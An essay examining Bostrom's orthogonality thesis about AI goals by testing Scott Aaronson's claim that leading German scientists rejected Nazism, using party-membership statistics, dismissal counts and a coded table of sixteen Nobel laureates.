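# What the conduct of elite scientists shows about intelligence and morality

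## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and how can history test it?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent, however clever or stupid, could have "more or less any final goal". If so, a very capable machine could pursue a trivial or monstrous goal, and its capability alone would not assure people that it would treat them well. Bostrom was writing about machines, but the debate that followed has drawn a good deal on human examples, particularly scientists. Scientists are the stock example of high intelligence, and in the twentieth century many of them faced choices with large moral consequences. German professors lived under Hitler, chemists and engineers made new weapons for several governments, and physicists built the atomic bomb and then argued about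 its use. Some writers take this history to show that the best minds tend to be decent, while others draw the opposite lesson from the brilliant people who served murderous regimes.

### Intelligence, goals and morality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A chemist may want a professorship in order to have a laboratory, and a laboratory in order to understand catalysis. In that case, only understanding catalysis is a final goal.

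This definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily admire in intelligent people, since skill at means-end reasoning does not guarantee wisdom or benevolence. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is completely indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and so be highly intelligent by this definition. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a philosophy blog post, suggests that the thesis strikes many readers as wrong because they picture intelligent humans as wise and benevolent, and so expect those traits to come with intelligence.

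Morality needs a similar division. Moral knowledge is the ability to tell what is right and reason well about it, while moral motivation is being moved to act on that judgement. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung gives the example of the amoralist, who might write excellent ethics papers and give sound ethical advice, yet feels no pull to follow it. The orthogonality thesis is about goals, so on Dung's reading it allows for a superintelligence (an AI far beyond humans in intellect) that answers every moral question correctly and doesn't care about the answers. Some philosophers reply that a genuine moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Whether or not they are right, the distinction is useful for historical cases. A physicist who knew that the dismissal of Jewish colleagues was wrong, and who kept quiet, had moral knowledge. Either the motivation was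 missing or something else outweighed it.

### Two readings of the thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The "more or less" in his wording allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complicated goals in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Apart from such exceptions, the thesis is that an agent could exist at every point. It does not describe where actual agents cluster, and Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice.

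The orthogonality thesis therefore covers two different claims. The possibility claim is that highly intelligent agents with bad goals can exist. The default claim is that intelligence, as it arises in practice, gives no push towards good goals. A person can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) comes close to doing so. It calls a superintelligence with a corrupt objective a coherent possibility, but also grants that smarter systems do better on average at considering the people they affect. Dung likewise observes that if superintelligence were very likely, but not certain, to be moral, the thesis would be true as worded but not in spirit.

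Writers sometimes conflate the two claims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) summarizes the thesis as roughly that there is "no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", which could mean either claim, but then explains it as the absence of a guarantee, which is only the possibility claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes AI safety advocates for defending the modest version when pressed and then reasoning as if they had shown that unfriendly AI is likely. The logical point is fair, since the possibility claim is compatible with any probability of bad goals from zero to one, as a participant in the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* notes.

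Some people deny that intelligence and values can be separated at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's survival, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Even if that is right, those values need not be moral, because values that serve survival can favour a person's own career or nation while doing terrible harm to others.

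### Aaronson's argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used history to argue against the thesis in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, an essay he published on his blog in March 2023, during a year of work on AI safety at OpenAI. He accepts the possibility claim, writing that there could be a superintelligence that cared only about making paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who care mostly about heroin. But he rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis, which is essentially the default claim. He thinks intelligence and goals usually diverge that far only when someone or something forces them apart. He believes "at most" in what he calls the Pretty Large Angle Thesis.

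The name is a joke about geometry, but it has an exact meaning in statistics. If each trait is treated as a list of deviations from its average, the correlation between two traits equals the cosine of the angle between them. Orthogonal traits are at 90 degrees and have a correlation of zero. A pretty large angle is somewhat less than 90 degrees and leaves a weak positive correlation. Aaronson offers no figure. Suppose for illustration that the correlation between intelligence and good conduct were 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, and that both traits followed a bell curve. People two standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly the top 2 per cent, would then behave somewhat better than average as a group, but about a third of them would still behave worse than the average person. Aaronson could therefore be right even if many brilliant people behaved badly.

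One of Aaronson's three pieces of evidence concerns German academics. He concedes that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious chairs, but says they were "mostly mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment for their first-rate colleagues". He says first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert found Hitler's ideology contemptible from beginning to end. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions.

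Aaronson also calls the Second World War as a whole "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people, and he lists Szilard, von Neumann, Bohr, Fermi and Turing among many others. Lastly, he argues that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their power to reach them. He credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, though he allows that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who built Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learned how to make a bomb. Anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis, he says, cannot regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement.

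The war is the weakest of these tests. Readers of the essay pointed out that the Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, on behalf of a dictator who purged intellectuals, and that the smaller side in a war usually loses anyway. A more serious problem is that the war shows morality affecting intelligence, not the reverse. If a regime drives out its scientists and its enemies take them in, the regime has lost talent because of its immorality. That effect is real and encouraging, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence made anybody good.

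The argument from education has a similar gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replied to Aaronson that knowledge helps people achieve goals they already have, and most people already have some moral goals. Education could therefore improve conduct without changing anyone's final goals. Education also differs from intelligence because schools teach a society's values along with facts, as German schools taught Nazi values under Hitler.

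The claim about the professors is still specific enough to check. Aaronson has since become more tentative. In a 2025 post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, he writes that he does not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. In the comments, he describes the human version of the thesis as the belief that a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi. He doubts strong forms of that belief and says the answer is not obvious.

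### What would count as evidence

One good case is enough to establish a possibility. Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, that if a single human being ever had some goal, however pathological, then a mind of human-level intelligence can have it. In a good case, the person's intelligence is beyond doubt and their goal is reasonably clear. The goal is harder to establish than it looks, because history records what people did and we have to infer their final goals from that. An engineer who accepted slave labour may have wanted rockets and had no wish for anyone to suffer. But a good case doesn't require cruelty. The paperclip maximiser has no malice either, and a scientist who would let others die for a career or a research programme is a fair human counterpart to it. No historical finding could refute the possibility claim, since even a complete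 absence of wicked geniuses would not show that one could never exist.

Lists of names cannot settle whether more intelligent people tend to be more ethical. Armstrong opens with a list that sets Darwin and Einstein against Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who supported Hitler, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme. He takes the range as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics. Aaronson also gives a list but draws the opposite conclusion. Neither man says how many scientists he chose from.

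The phrase "mostly mediocrities" shows why that number matters. Few professors in any country are of the first rank. If 5 per cent are, and eminence has no bearing on politics, then 95 per cent of Nazi professors will be second-raters. Aaronson's sentence and the default claim could therefore both be true. It is more informative to compare the share of first-rank scientists who joined the NSDAP (the National Socialist German Workers' Party, or Nazi Party) with the share of their less eminent colleagues who did. The colleagues' share is the base rate, meaning how common joining was in the population with which the elite is compared. Aaronson's view predicts a lower rate among first-rank scientists, while the default claim predicts no difference once other causes are accounted for.

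Elites are also small by definition, so even a large gap between them and their colleagues can be due to chance. If a quarter of ordinary professors joined the party and leading professors were just as likely to join, a group of twenty leading professors would still include two or fewer members about one time in eleven.

Selection effects, which are patterns caused by how people got into the sample rather than by the factor under study, can also distort the comparison. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and barred them from the party, so their absence from its rolls doesn't show what they would have chosen had they been free to join. As one of Aaronson's readers remarked, wanting freedom or safety does not make a refugee more moral than other people. A fair comparison has to be limited to scientists who had the choice, and it should match them for age, field and prospects. A famous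 scientist with offers from abroad had less to gain from party membership than a lecturer waiting for a professorship. Aaronson's own word, "resentment", suggests a motive of this kind, which would produce a difference between first-rate and second-rate scientists even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's goals.

Even a clear result would be about human minds, which Bostrom describes as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, made the same objection in the comments on Aaronson's essay. Aaronson replied that he had no other minds to look at. He also said his analogies left him far from confident.

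### Judging conduct

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that taking part in murder counts against a person, or that helping persecuted colleagues counts in their favour. Party membership is a weaker sign because some people joined out of conviction and others for promotion or under pressure. On its own, it suggests compliance more than belief. Risk also matters, since refusing in Berlin in 1942 could be far more dangerous than petitioning in Chicago in 1945. This makes silence under a dictatorship hard to interpret.

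The atomic bomb does not fit this scheme. Defenders of its use against Japan hold that it ended the war sooner and spared more lives than it took. Critics hold that it was a deliberate killing of civilians and that Japan might have surrendered without it. As long as thoughtful people disagree about this, one cannot classify the scientists who opposed the bomb as moral and their colleagues as immoral. But one can ask whether scientists on either side thought about the victims and whether they acted on their own judgement at some personal sacrifice. The answers bear on moral motivation whichever side was right. Aaronson credits Allied weapons work to the good side, which is defensible but assumes an answer to the question in dispute. His view also fits poorly with some of the names on his list, as a reader noted about John von Neumann, who favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet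 Union.

Aaronson says in the comments that kindliness, in his experience, doesn't correlate with intelligence or education, but that making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does. Whether to build or use an atomic bomb was about as unfamiliar a situation as scientists have ever faced. This is awkward for his position, because his refined claim applies most directly to the cases that are hardest to score.

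### Eminence and intelligence

Few of these scientists ever took an intelligence test, so for most of them this report uses scientific achievement as a proxy for intelligence. It defines an elite scientist as a researcher whom peers rank near the top of a field, as shown by a major prize, a chair or the directorship of an institute. Such recognition depends on intelligence, but also on persistence, good teachers, luck and the choice of a problem that turned out to be fruitful. Bostrom allows that even an extremely intelligent agent may fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domains. A great physicist, for example, may be a poor judge of politics.

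The measure is less reliable still for Germany after 1933, because politics helped decide who got the chairs. A ranking from that period partly reflects conduct, so it is safer to rank people by their earlier work or by the judgement of foreign peers. Hindsight can bias a ranking in the same way. Aaronson says that Martin Heidegger and Paul de Man are exactly the sort of "philosophers" (his quotation marks) he would have expected to become Nazis, but Heidegger held a chair and had an international reputation before Hitler came to power. If thinkers are ranked lower because of their politics, the rankings will show a link between ability and politics whether or not one exists.

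Finally, a comparison of leading scientists with ordinary ones covers only a narrow range of ability, since nearly every physics professor is far above the general average. A weak relation between ability and moral conduct across the whole population could be undetectable within that range. Even if great and competent physicists joined the party at equal rates, physicists as a group could still have differed from everyone else.

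## How many German academics went along with the Nazi regime?

To judge whether leading scientists behaved better than their colleagues, we need to know how those colleagues behaved. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about 6,100 people taught at Germany's 23 universities, from full professors to language instructors. Over the next twelve years the regime drove out about a fifth of them, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestors or wives. Almost everyone else stayed at work, and few objected in public. Estimates of the share who joined the Nazi Party range from two-fifths to two-thirds.

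Very few German academics had joined the Nazis before 1933. The historian Michael Grüttner (in *Herman-Walther Frey*, ed. Custodis, 2014) describes most university teachers as conservatives who mourned the German Empire and saw the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed it, mainly as the shameful result of a lost war. He concludes that they helped wreck the republic but contributed little to the Nazis' rise. Many professors nonetheless welcomed the Nazi government at once, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Controlling the Universities*.

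Antisemitism was also widespread among German academics, and it showed mostly in appointments. In 1924 about 9 per cent of university teachers in Prussia, the largest German state, belonged to the Jewish community, but few of them held chairs. The University of Tübingen had almost no Jewish teachers. Its chancellor said in February 1933 that Tübingen had solved the "Jewish question" by never talking about it. Professors with such views could work under Hitler without changing most of their opinions.

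### The civil service law and the dismissals

On 7 April 1933 the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, the first law with an "Aryan paragraph", as Humboldt University of Berlin's *The removal of unwanted students* notes. Under its rules, one Jewish grandparent was enough to end a career. The law also allowed ministries to dismiss officials whose past politics put their loyalty in doubt. At first it exempted Jewish officials who had fought at the front in the First World War, had lost a father or son in it, or had held their posts since before August 1914. A regulation in May extended the law to lecturers who were not civil servants. Grüttner and Kinas trace how the purge continued after the law in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*.

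The exemptions lasted less than three years. Decrees under the Nuremberg race laws forced out the remaining Jewish teachers at the end of 1935, and in 1937 the ministries turned to academics with Jewish wives. The systematic purge mostly stopped in 1939, although party officials kept pursuing individuals. The Nazi governor of Saxony removed the Dresden botanist Friedrich Tobler, whose wife was Jewish, in March 1945, two months before the Red Army entered the city.

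Grüttner and Kinas counted 901 dismissals among 4,358 teachers, or 20.7 per cent, at 15 well-documented universities. They estimated the national total at about 1,145, or 18.6 per cent, because most of the other eight universities had lost a smaller share. Grüttner's 2024 book *Talar und Hakenkreuz* gives a newer figure of 1,199. Berlin and Frankfurt lost more than a third of their teachers, while Tübingen lost 4 per cent. Tübingen's low figure is no credit to it, because it had never hired Jews and so had few people to dismiss.

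About 80 per cent of those dismissed lost their posts on antisemitic grounds, though fewer than a third belonged to the Jewish community, according to Grüttner's *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* (2022). Many were Christians whom the regime classified as Jewish because of their grandparents. Of the 901 people Grüttner and Kinas traced, 38 died at the hands of the regime and another 36 took their own lives.

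Most of the dismissed therefore had no decision to make. The remaining fifth includes socialists, liberals, churchmen and some conservatives who spoke out. One of these conservatives was the Hamburg historian Justus Hashagen, a nationalist who openly disliked the new rulers until colleagues or others denounced him and the authorities retired him early. The group also includes four active Nazis who lost their posts over accusations of homosexuality.

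### Protest, silence and public support

Apart from occasional protests on behalf of individual scholars, resistance from their peers was "largely absent", according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Dismissal Letter for Professor Eugen Mittwoch*. At the 15 universities they studied, Grüttner and Kinas found 29 teachers who left for political reasons without facing dismissal themselves. That is fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 3,450 colleagues whom the regime left in place.

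Their definition has to be narrow because some of the academics who resigned would very probably have been dismissed anyway. Grüttner and Kinas class such departures with the dismissals. A press list from the spring of 1933, reprinted in JTA's *Men of Learning, Non-Jews and Jews, Whom Nazis Fired*, records several resignations in Berlin, including those of the chemists Fritz Haber and Michael Polanyi, who were both of Jewish descent. Not all of the 29 left in protest. The mathematician Carl Siegel emigrated in 1940, apparently because his experience of the First World War had left him terrified of another war.

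Resignation is also a demanding test, because professors who resigned lost their salary and often had to leave the country, while those who stayed could still help people quietly. Max Planck intervened for several threatened colleagues. But when the chemist Otto Hahn suggested in July 1933 gathering as many prominent professors as possible for a joint protest, Planck thought it hopeless. If 30 professors stood up against the government today, he replied, 150 would declare their solidarity with Hitler tomorrow "because they want the posts". Nobody tested his prediction, but Grüttner and Kinas think he understood the academic job market, and for that reason they call a united stand by the universities unrealistic.

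Some academics declared their support before any posts fell vacant. On 28 February 1933 a group of Berlin University teachers published a statement supporting the Hitler government and urged colleagues to sign it, as Roßberg describes in *Statement by Berlin University instructors in support of the Hitler regime*. This was more than five weeks before the civil service law and before the March election, which counts against them. The best-known declaration came that November, when Martin Heidegger, the surgeon Ferdinand Sauerbruch and other professors professed their loyalty to Hitler at a rally in Leipzig. Several hundred academics signed it. Refusing was riskier by then, so a signature is weaker evidence of enthusiasm.

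Professional interest could also lead academics to declare their support. In 1933, 37 leading professors of dentistry announced a "united front" and accepted the principle of authority and a single leadership for their profession. *Der Anteil der NSDAP-Mitglieder unter den zahnärztlichen Hochschullehrern* (Groß, Westemeier and Bitterich) places this in the context of a long rivalry between university-trained dentists and a larger group of practitioners without degrees. Both groups wanted the new government's favour, and their leaders competed to offer it more support.

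These lists show that the regime had academic supporters and that some were eminent. But none of the lists is a sample, so estimating the rate of support would require knowing how many people had the chance to sign and declined. Party records are more useful here because they cover everyone.

### How many joined the party

Historians have counted Nazi Party members in several disciplines and at individual universities, but the national figures are estimates. Grüttner wrote in 2010 that perhaps two-thirds of all university teachers had joined by 1945, though Groß and colleagues point out that he based this on his own impressions, not a systematic count. Michael Buddrus and Sigrid Fritzlar, who studied the professors of Rostock, supposed that about 40 per cent of university professors across Germany had joined. The usual figure for doctors comes from the historian Michael Kater, who drew his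 own samples of the medical profession.

The counts come from four sources. Ute Deichmann examined the careers of 445 biologists for *Biologists under Hitler*, which H-Net (1996) reviewed. Kiel University has published figures for its own professors. Groß and colleagues spent more than two and a half years checking every dental academic they could identify against the Nazi Party's card index and other archives. Schneider, Wolters and Seifert (2025) did similar work in *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology*, which covers the heads of pharmacology institutes in Germany and, from 1938, Austria.

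| Group | Source | Sample | Method | Share in the NSDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All university teachers | Grüttner | None | Estimate from general knowledge of the field | About two-thirds by 1945 |
| All university professors | Buddrus and Fritzlar | None beyond Rostock | Estimate made alongside a local study | About 40% |
| Pharmacology institute directors | Schneider and colleagues | 48 who held office under the regime | Party, ministry, university and denazification files | 63% (30) |
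| Dental academics | Groß and colleagues | 300, excluding those of Jewish descent | Party card index, other archives and published biographies | 62.3% (187) |
| Professors at Kiel | Kiel University | 303 who taught there in 1932–42 | Count from the university's register of scholars | 60% (181) |
| Biologists | Deichmann, reviewed by H-Net | Those of her 445 who stayed in Germany | Quantitative study of careers | 53.2% |
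| Doctors | Kater, cited by Groß and colleagues | Samples of the profession, mostly practitioners | Extrapolation from the samples | 45% |

The pharmacology figure needs checking. According to the paper's abstract, 63 per cent of the directors belonged to the party "and/or other National Socialist organizations", but the results section shows that this figure counts only party members, 30 men out of 48. Another 13 had no recorded party membership but belonged to some other Nazi body. Including them would raise the total to 43, or 90 per cent, but that broader figure means much less. For example, it includes Wolfgang Heubner, who repeatedly criticised National Socialism and whose only known membership was in the air-raid protection league. Schneider and colleagues also quote Kater's figure for doctors as 49 per cent, not 45.

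The two national estimates differ by more than any two of the counts do. Part of the gap may be because Grüttner's estimate covers junior lecturers, who had stronger reasons to join the party, while Buddrus and Fritzlar's covers only professors. Most of the counts fit Grüttner's estimate better, but they over-represent groups where high rates would be expected. Medicine had an unusually large share of party members, and the regime had set out to politicise the University of Kiel completely. Deichmann's biologists seem more typical of academic science, and their rate suggests that about half is a safer guess for university teachers in general than either national estimate.

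All these rates are minimums to some degree, because a missing party index card makes a member look like a non-member. According to Groß and colleagues, about 12 million of the original 20 million or so cards survive. They filled the gaps from other archives where they could and think they missed few dental academics. The pharmacology rate is also based on only 48 directors, so four fewer members would have brought it down to the biologists' level.

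### Were academics worse than other Germans?

By the end of the war the party had roughly eight million members in a country of about fifty million adults, or around one adult in six. Even a 40 per cent membership rate among academics is much higher than that, but the raw comparison is unfair, mostly in ways that make academics look more enthusiastic about Nazism than they were.

Sex makes the largest difference to this comparison. The party was overwhelmingly male, and so were the universities, where women made up 74 of 6,140 teachers in the last months of the republic. If every party member had been a man, one man in three would have belonged. Some women joined, so the true rate among men was a little lower. If 60 per cent of professors were members, their rate was more than three times that of the whole population but only about twice that of men. If the 40 per cent estimate is right,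 the difference between professors and other men is small.

Age also affects the comparison. The adult population includes people who had retired before 1933 and had nothing to gain from joining the party, whereas most university teachers were in the middle of their careers. They also depended on the state. Candidates for a post had to pass a political assessment as well as an academic one, and joining the party could help. According to Kiel University, new civil servants had to be members from 1939, a rule that didn't apply to farmers or shopkeepers, so many early-career researchers felt obliged to join. The right comparison would be with other male officials of the same age, such as judges and grammar-school teachers.

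Comparisons between the professions need the same caution. Schneider and colleagues observe that pharmacology directors joined more often than doctors. But the doctors include women and private practitioners who never needed a ministry's approval, while every director held a post that the state had to fill.

These corrections remove most of the case for saying that scholars were keener on Nazism than other people, but they don't show that scholarship held anyone back. Aaronson thinks a PhD might make people less likely to become Nazis, and he may be right, other things being equal. But other things were not equal in the universities, and about half of the teachers joined the party despite any restraint their learning provided.

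### What a party card shows

When academics joined the party is better evidence of their motives than how many joined. At Kiel, the number of members among the professors rose from 19 to 81 in 1933, stayed level for four years, and then rose to 153 in 1937. It stayed level because the party's leaders, fearing an influx of opportunists, closed admissions on 1 May 1933 and did not relax the ban until 1937. The pharmacologists followed the same pattern. Of the 30 who joined, two did so before Hitler took power, 11 in 1933, and the other 17 between 1937 and 1941.

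Those who joined before 1933 are the likeliest believers, since membership then brought little advantage. They made up only about one in ten party members at Kiel and one in fifteen among the pharmacologists, but some sympathisers may have held back because the state had not allowed its officials to belong. Among later recruits, conviction and ambition are hard to separate. Long-standing members mocked those who rushed to join after the March 1933 election as the *Märzgefallene*, the "March fallen". In Deichmann's study, too, the reasons for joining seem to have been mostly professional. She found that biologists did not need to be party members to work, and that membership seems to have mattered less after 1937.

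A person who joined the Nazi Party to get promoted may have had no wicked final goal, but he still did harm by lending his name to it while it persecuted his colleagues.

Party membership is also an unreliable measure of how far academics went along with the regime. The pharmacologist Walther Straub belonged to no Nazi organisation, and his files contain no hint of his politics. Yet when he opened the German Pharmacological Society's congress in Munich in 1936, he celebrated the "happy rebirth" of the armed forces and offered them the society's services in the study of poison gas. He was 62 and at the height of his career, so he had little to gain from joining the party. Goswin Frenken, a philologist at Cologne, was a party member but lost his post and died in the Flossenbürg concentration camp in 1944.

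Hachtmann reports Grüttner's finding that 53 per cent of the scholars who received chairs in 1937 and 1938 were not party members, so it was possible to get a chair without joining. In the first years of the dictatorship the ministries had filled new posts with reliable Nazis, but from about 1936 professional merit regained some weight, and even a hostile report from a party office was no longer decisive. Rearmament gave the government a practical reason to want competent people. But the figure does not show how many scholars refused to join, because the party had been closed to most newcomers for the previous four years, and some of these men may have joined as soon as they could. Grüttner also holds that a scholar who did not seem at least loyal to the regime had no chance of getting ahead, whatever his party status.

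### Why younger academics gained most

The purge came when university posts were so scarce that people already spoke of a lost generation. In 1931 there were 1,721 full professors and 2,665 qualified scholars waiting below them, many of them *Privatdozenten*, who had the right to lecture but no salaried post. Prussia cut its spending on universities by more than a third between 1930 and 1932. According to the professors' association, only about a third of junior scholars in the arts and sciences faculties could ever expect a chair, and in medicine only one in seven.

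The dismissals changed those odds within months. Otto Girndt, for example, was an assistant at the pharmacology institute in Frankfurt who qualified as a lecturer in 1933, aged 37 or 38. That year he joined the party and the SA, its paramilitary wing, and became acting head of the institute when the regime expelled its Jewish director, Werner Lipschitz. A year later he got the chair at Düsseldorf, against the faculty's wishes. The chair was vacant because the regime had expelled another Jewish pharmacologist, Philipp Ellinger, and Otto Krayer had refused to take it.

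Removing Jewish academics opened up chairs and also reduced the competition for them, because most Jewish academics had held junior posts. In pharmacology, at least, the men who benefited were not unusually young. Schneider and colleagues found that the average age of new directors was almost the same as in the years before 1933. Many of these men would otherwise have kept waiting for a chair.

Junior academics were also easier to pressure. They had no civil service protection, and after 1934 the ministry could withdraw a lecturer's right to teach whenever the university's interest seemed to require it. From 1933 they had to belong to the Nazi lecturers' association, while established professors did not. Schneider and colleagues found no evidence of membership for 16 pharmacologists who should have belonged, so either the rule was not applied to everyone or the records are incomplete.

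Nazi students spent 1933 and 1934 attacking "reactionary" and "calcified" professors, and Grüttner says the takeover of the universities had the character of a generational conflict. The regime then abolished the election of rectors and appointed professors it trusted instead. This took power away from the senior men who had run the universities, but lecturers without a chair lost little. Grüttner thinks it no coincidence that the largest number of the regime's academic supporters came from the younger ranks, whose prospects the purge had improved.

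This pattern was strong among the pharmacologists. Of the 27 directors who took up their posts between 1933 and 1945, 22 (81 per cent) were party members, compared with 8 of the other 21 (38 per cent). The numbers are small, and some of the older men retired or died before they had much time to join. The ministries were also choosing party members in the early years, so the candidates' own decisions do not fully explain the difference. Still, both groups did the same job in the same field, and nothing suggests that the older directors were more intelligent.

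Any test of Aaronson's claim about first-rate and second-rate scholars therefore has to allow for age and rank. Fame in science usually comes late, and in 1933 the famous scientists were mostly older men with secure chairs. Planck was 75 that year and David Hilbert was 71, and neither needed anything the party could offer.

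## Did the best scientists reject Nazism?

Aaronson's claim concerns the top of the academic profession, so a fair test needs a list of leading scholars compiled without regard to politics. The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine come close. Swedish institutions chose the winners from nominations made in many countries, and they continued to honour Germans even after Hitler forbade them to accept. Counting scientists who won after the war also includes people who were still young in 1933. As von der Heyden, Heinze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decline of German and rise of North-American hegemony in science*, the prizes miss many equally good researchers, who occupy what the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman called the "41st chair". The prizes also leave out mathematics and philosophy.

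### Sixteen laureates

The table covers 16 laureates who worked in Germany or Austria at some time between 1933 and 1945 and whom racial laws did not bar from the Nazi Party (NSDAP). An active supporter used his position to promote Nazi ideas or policies. A party member joined but did not campaign. An accommodator stayed out of the party but worked with the regime largely on its terms. An opponent obstructed the regime or withdrew from a post or from public life. The labels are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

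| Laureate | Born | Prize | In the NSDAP | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp Lenard | 1862 | Physics 1905 | Yes | Active supporter |
| Johannes Stark | 1874 | Physics 1919 | Yes | Active supporter |
| Konrad Lorenz | 1903 | Medicine 1973 | Yes | Active supporter |
| Werner Forssmann | 1904 | Medicine 1956 | Yes | Party member |
| Adolf Butenandt | 1903 | Chemistry 1939 | Yes | Party member |
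| Hans Jensen | 1907 | Physics 1963 | Yes | Party member |
| Richard Kuhn | 1900 | Chemistry 1938 | No | Accommodator |
| Werner Heisenberg | 1901 | Physics 1932 | No | Accommodator |
| Otto Hahn | 1879 | Chemistry 1944 | No | Accommodator |
| Walther Bothe | 1891 | Physics 1954 | No | Accommodator |
| Peter Debye | 1884 | Chemistry 1936 | No (Dutch citizen) | Accommodator |
| Max Planck | 1858 | Physics 1918 | No | Accommodator |
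| Walther Nernst | 1864 | Chemistry 1920 | No | Opponent |
| Erwin Schrödinger | 1887 | Physics 1933 | No | Opponent |
| Heinrich Wieland | 1877 | Chemistry 1927 | No | Opponent |
| Max von Laue | 1879 | Physics 1914 | No | Opponent |

At least 14 other laureates stayed for some or all of the period: Alder, Bergius, Bosch, Diels, Domagk, Hans Fischer, Lynen, Paul, Ruska, Spemann, Staudinger, Windaus, Wittig and Ziegler. The table over-represents well-known cases, and historians write more about villains and heroes than about people who avoided attention.

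Lorenz, an Austrian who studied animal behaviour, joined the party soon after Germany annexed Austria in 1938 and lectured for its race policy office. In *Unseeded players* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the biochemist Max Perutz describes how Lorenz called for the elimination of "inferior" people and later joined a unit that tested the aptitudes of Germans, Poles and people of mixed parentage in occupied Poland. Forty years later, Lorenz said he had not realised that "elimination" meant murder.

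The motives of the three ordinary party members are harder to judge. Forssmann, a surgeon who had passed a catheter into his own heart in 1929, joined in 1932, before Hitler took power. Jensen, a nuclear theorist, joined in 1937. Butenandt joined in 1936, the year he took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biochemistry. He later took part in racial research with the geneticist Otmar von Verschuer, although Humboldt University of Berlin's *Adolf Butenandt* reports no proof so far that he committed medical crimes. Proctor (2000) calls him a National Socialist in the subtitle of *Adolf Butenandt (1903–1995)*, while other historians think he served the regime loyally but kept an inner distance from it.

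Perutz calls Kuhn a Nazi, although Kuhn never joined the party and made no antisemitic statements in public. *Ein dunkles Kapitel*, a history of Heidelberg's laureates, records that he denounced three Jewish co-workers of his colleague Otto Meyerhof to the head office of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran Germany's leading research institutes. He also led research on poison gas, and he knew of experiments on concentration camp prisoners and defended the experiments as medically useful.

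Some of the other scientists who accommodated the regime were far less compromised. Bothe lost his Heidelberg chair for political reasons in 1934, and Planck found him a post at a Kaiser Wilhelm institute, according to Heidelberg University. But in 1943 Russian prisoners of war worked on building his cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Hahn helped individuals, but his former collaborator Lise Meitner, whom the Nazis had driven into exile, did not think that was enough. In 1945 she wrote to him, "You have all worked for Nazi Germany and never even attempted passive resistance."

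The opponents had failings too. Schrödinger left Berlin voluntarily in 1933 but made no open protest. He later took a chair at Graz, and after Germany annexed Austria he published a letter welcoming the new order. The regime dismissed him anyway. It is doubtful whether Nernst counts as an opponent, because he was close to seventy and mostly just withdrew. Wieland took more risks by letting students with Jewish ancestry work in his Munich laboratory and testifying for one of them at a treason trial in 1944.

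### How the coding changes the result

Three of the 16 laureates (19 per cent) actively supported Nazism, and six (38 per cent) joined the party, or seven (44 per cent) if Kuhn is included for his denunciations. Twelve (75 per cent) went along with the regime if that means everyone not classed as an opponent. Counting Planck as an opponent reduces this to 11. *Nobel Prize Winners Walther Nernst, Albert Einstein, Max Planck, Robert Millikan*, from German History in Documents and Images, in effect does so by contrasting him with the majority who made arrangements with the regime.

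The laureates' rate of 38 per cent, compared with about half of all academics, modestly favours Aaronson's view, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If each laureate had an even chance of joining, six or fewer of the 16 would have joined more than a fifth of the time. The 14 missing laureates could also change the rate substantially. If none of them joined, it would be 20 per cent, and if half did, it would be 43 per cent.

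Age explains party membership better than eminence does. Four of the six laureates who were under 35 in 1933 joined the party, compared with two of the ten older men. The pharmacology directors divided by age in much the same way. It is implausible that Planck's generation mostly stayed out because it was more intelligent than Butenandt's.

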